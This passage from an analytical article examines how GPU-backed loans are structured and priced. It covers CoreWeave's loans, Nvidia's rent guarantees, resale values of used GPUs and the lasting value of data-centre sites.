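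Suppose a lender advances $30,000, or 75%, on an H100 that cost $40,000, at 5.9% interest over five equal yearly payments. Each payment is about $7,100, and the GPU has to bring in 1.3 times that, or $9,230 a year, after running costs. A customer who has promised to pay for every hour of the year must pay at least $1.45 an hour to cover this and the running costs. The table shows how the debt shrinks.

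| End of year | Debt left | Book value, six-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24,700 | $33,300 |
| 2 | $19,000 | $26,700 |
| 3 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| 4 | $6,700 | $13,300 |
| 5 | $0 | $6,700 |

The debt is always below book value, but lenders can't sell a machine for its book value. On the first rent path, the three-year-old H100 is worth $12,900, and its owner still owes $13,000. If rents fell to an eighth, the lender would lose nearly all of that $13,000 unless the customer kept paying.

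### The customer is the security

CoreWeave has borrowed against broadly the same hardware on very different terms. In the table, SOFR is the benchmark rate for overnight loans secured by US government bonds. It was about 3.65% in mid-2026.

| CoreWeave loan | Customers behind it | Length | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion, March 2026 | One strong company, reportedly Meta | 6 years | SOFR + 2.25 points (about 5.9%) |
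| $3.1 billion, 2026 | Two companies with weaker credit | 5.5 years | SOFR + 4.50 |
| $2.6 billion, August 2026 | Contracts averaging three years | 5 years | SOFR + 5.50 |
| $4.3 billion, December 2026 | Meta | 6 years | 7% to 7.5% expected |

CoreWeave announced the terms of the first two loans. Data Gravity gives the rate on the third, and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) describes the newest. The gap of more than three percentage points between the rates on the first and third loans reflects who the customer is and how long it has promised to pay.

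The same pattern holds for smaller borrowers. Lambda borrowed $926 million in August 2026 at three percentage points over SOFR because it had a contract with a company of good credit. A small neocloud without such a customer still gets quotes of eight or nine points over. In an example from Data Gravity, the owner of a 1,024-GPU cluster with a four-year contract at $3.25 per GPU-hour, worth $117 million, would need roughly $30 million in cash before switching it on.

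The August loan departs from the original design because it runs for five years, while the contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). If CoreWeave repays in equal instalments, it will still owe about 45% of the loan, or $1.2 billion, when an average contract ends. It will then have to find new customers for three-year-old GPUs, and the lenders will depend on the sort of valuation that the older loans avoided.

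A strong customer doesn't remove all the risk either. Meta's five-year bonds paid about 5.0% when CoreWeave's first Meta loan cost 5.9%. Nishball and colleagues attribute the extra 0.9 points to the risk that CoreWeave fails to run the cluster properly. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, the company's filed contracts require the customer to pay only if it delivers. A late building can therefore interrupt the payments that the lenders rely on.

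CoreWeave told investors on its 10 November call that customers had paid in advance on 70% of its deals that year, in some cases for the whole contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*. These prepayments help CoreWeave buy the GPUs with less borrowing, but they also leave less of the contract for lenders to collect. Where the terms are public, the loan agreements count only what the customer still owes.

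### How much lenders now advance

Under one loan agreement that CoreWeave has filed, lenders advance 90% against contracts reportedly with Microsoft and 75% against contracts with OpenAI. In November the company told investors that its deal loans could cover 70% to 100% of the spending, and that the next would cover more than 90%. Some reports describe lenders cutting the share of the cost they advance from 80% to 50%, but CoreWeave's loan terms do not show a general cut of that size.

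Lenders could plausibly cut their advance to 50% for borrowers without a strong customer. In the H100 example, a lender that requires cash flow of 1.3 times the loan payments can advance 80% if it assumes a rent of $1.52 an hour, but only 50% if it assumes $1.10. A lender that doubts the rent will last beyond the first contract could easily assume the lower rent. The interest rate matters less, since raising it from 5.9% to 10% lowers a 75% loan to 67%. Banks and investors seem to value the equipment more cautiously than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026).

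Lenders have raised interest rates even for the best customers. CoreWeave expects to pay 7% to 7.5% on its December loan for Meta's contract, compared with 5.9% in March. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* noted that the Federal Reserve raised rates in between. But central banks usually move by a quarter or half a point at a time, so lenders are probably also charging more for the risk.

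Musk went further in October, writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, took this as confirmation that such companies have large debts coming due that they cannot refinance. CoreWeave's new loan six weeks later is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Musk's SpaceX also competes with neoclouds for customers and had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs.

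### Nvidia as guarantor

Customers with strong credit can support only a limited amount of borrowing, and Nvidia has begun to fill their role. Nishball and colleagues report that Nvidia's promises to rent unsold capacity from neoclouds typically run for six years at agreed prices, and that Nvidia takes a share of any rent above those prices in return.

In one example, a neocloud rents out GB300s at $6.75 an hour in the first year, when Nvidia's guaranteed price is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. Over six years, Nvidia collects about 18% of the rent. The neocloud's yearly return is 25.4%, compared with 40.7% if it could finance the same GPUs without Nvidia.

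If the market collapses and Nvidia has to pay, the neocloud breaks even or takes a small loss, but still covers its loan payments. Lenders therefore base the loan's size on the guaranteed prices and rely on Nvidia's credit rating for safety. SemiAnalysis advises lenders on these deals, so its forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI debt by 2029 deserves some caution.

Nvidia wants to extend the idea far beyond single deals. In August it signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for its customers, according to NVIDIA (2026). Data Gravity reports that Nvidia kept an option to guarantee $125 billion of the total. By October Nvidia had already put more than $170 billion at risk, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*.

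Nvidia's backing is not always enough to close a loan. Zankore, an Indonesian company founded in August 2026, arranged to borrow $3.1 billion for Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia offered to take up to 100 megawatts of any capacity Zankore could not rent out. The five banks that arranged the loan planned to pass parts of it to other lenders by the end of October but still had not done so in December. Faisal (2026), in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*, calls this the clearest sign yet that Nvidia's backing no longer guarantees funding.

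Two obstacles account for much of the delay, though. Nvidia and Zankore had not settled the terms of the guarantee, and the banks needed a US export licence before they could go ahead, according to CFi.CN's *英伟达31亿AI芯片贷款销售遇阻 背书仍未敲定* (2026). The loan pays 3.30 percentage points over SOFR, less than CoreWeave paid on contracts with weaker customers. Lenders who would accept that rate with a finished guarantee may reasonably refuse it without one.

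The guarantees have a deeper weakness, because Nvidia would have to pay out on them in the same slump that cut its own income. Data Gravity points out that every party to these loans depends on AI demand, so a lender with ten Nvidia-backed loans is exposed to the same risk on all of them.

### What a lender could take back

If the customer and the guarantor both fail, the lender is left with the GPUs. Data Gravity distinguishes three values for them. The first is book value, which follows from the depreciation schedule. The second is the price of a running cluster, for which a buyer might pay 50% to 70% of the new price if the equipment is two or three years old. The third is the forced-sale price. A lender that had to remove the machines, test them and sell them quickly might get 30% to 50%, before the cost of installing them elsewhere.

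A forced sale of the $40,000 H100 would bring $12,000 to $20,000. That would roughly cover the $13,000 owed after three years, but perhaps not the $19,000 owed after two. The percentages are uncertain because few sales are on record. One three-year collection of used-GPU sales covers 10,911 units that sold for $26.3 million in total, or about $2,400 each, so it must consist mainly of older and cheaper models. A forced sale on the scale of one CoreWeave loan would put billions of dollars' worth of GPUs into that market.

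Keeping the cluster running should preserve more of its value, and some lenders have arranged for this. Under a $5 billion debt deal from June 2025, xAI's lenders can take over its Colossus cluster in Memphis and rent it out until they have recovered their money. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that lenders would want to do this, because a cluster's value depends on how well it is working and on staff who know its quirks and could leave. A lender that planned ahead could hire another neocloud to run the cluster, but in a slump the lender would compete with other owners for tenants.

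### Buildings and power

Chips make up two-thirds of the $4.5 million that the Bank of Italy economists estimate for each rack. The other third is electrical equipment ($530,000), cooling ($380,000), the building ($240,000), land ($120,000) and other items ($240,000). The chips have a much shorter life than the rest. If they last six years and everything else lasts twenty, annual depreciation is $500,000 on the chips and $75,000 on the rest. After six years, the chips have a book value of zero and the rest has a book value of about $1.05 million, or 23% of the original outlay.

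Twenty years is an assumption, but tenants do commit to buildings for longer than to chips. The Bitcoin miner TeraWulf signed ten-year agreements worth $3.7 billion to host equipment for Fluidstack, a neocloud. Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of the lease payments in exchange for a stake in TeraWulf. CoreWeave's agreement with Core Scientific runs for twelve years.

Nvidia makes the same distinction in its guarantee of up to $105 billion on OpenAI's Ohio site, which covers the cost of the buildings, power and transmission lines but not Nvidia's own equipment, according to Data Gravity's reading of the filed document. Data Gravity takes this as a sign that even Nvidia will not guarantee a minimum price for used chips. That may be too strong, since Nvidia guarantees rents on chips elsewhere, which is close to guaranteeing their price. Colette Kress explained in November that the Ohio guarantee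 also applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

Feeley expects that when neoclouds fail, most of the recoverable money will be in sites with a working power supply and the right to a grid connection. The former mining companies that now host AI equipment are a good precedent. But lenders on GPUs often have no claim on the site. A neocloud that rents its hall can pledge only the machines, and the landlord keeps the power connection. If the neocloud stops paying rent, the lender may have to pay the landlord to keep the GPUs running while looking for a buyer.

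The long-lived part could also lose value. A hall designed for one generation of racks may need new cooling and cabling for the next. Powered sites also sell at a premium because they are scarce, and that premium would shrink if AI companies stopped building. Factories and other heavy users of electricity could still use the land and the large grid connection, but most would not pay what an AI company pays today.
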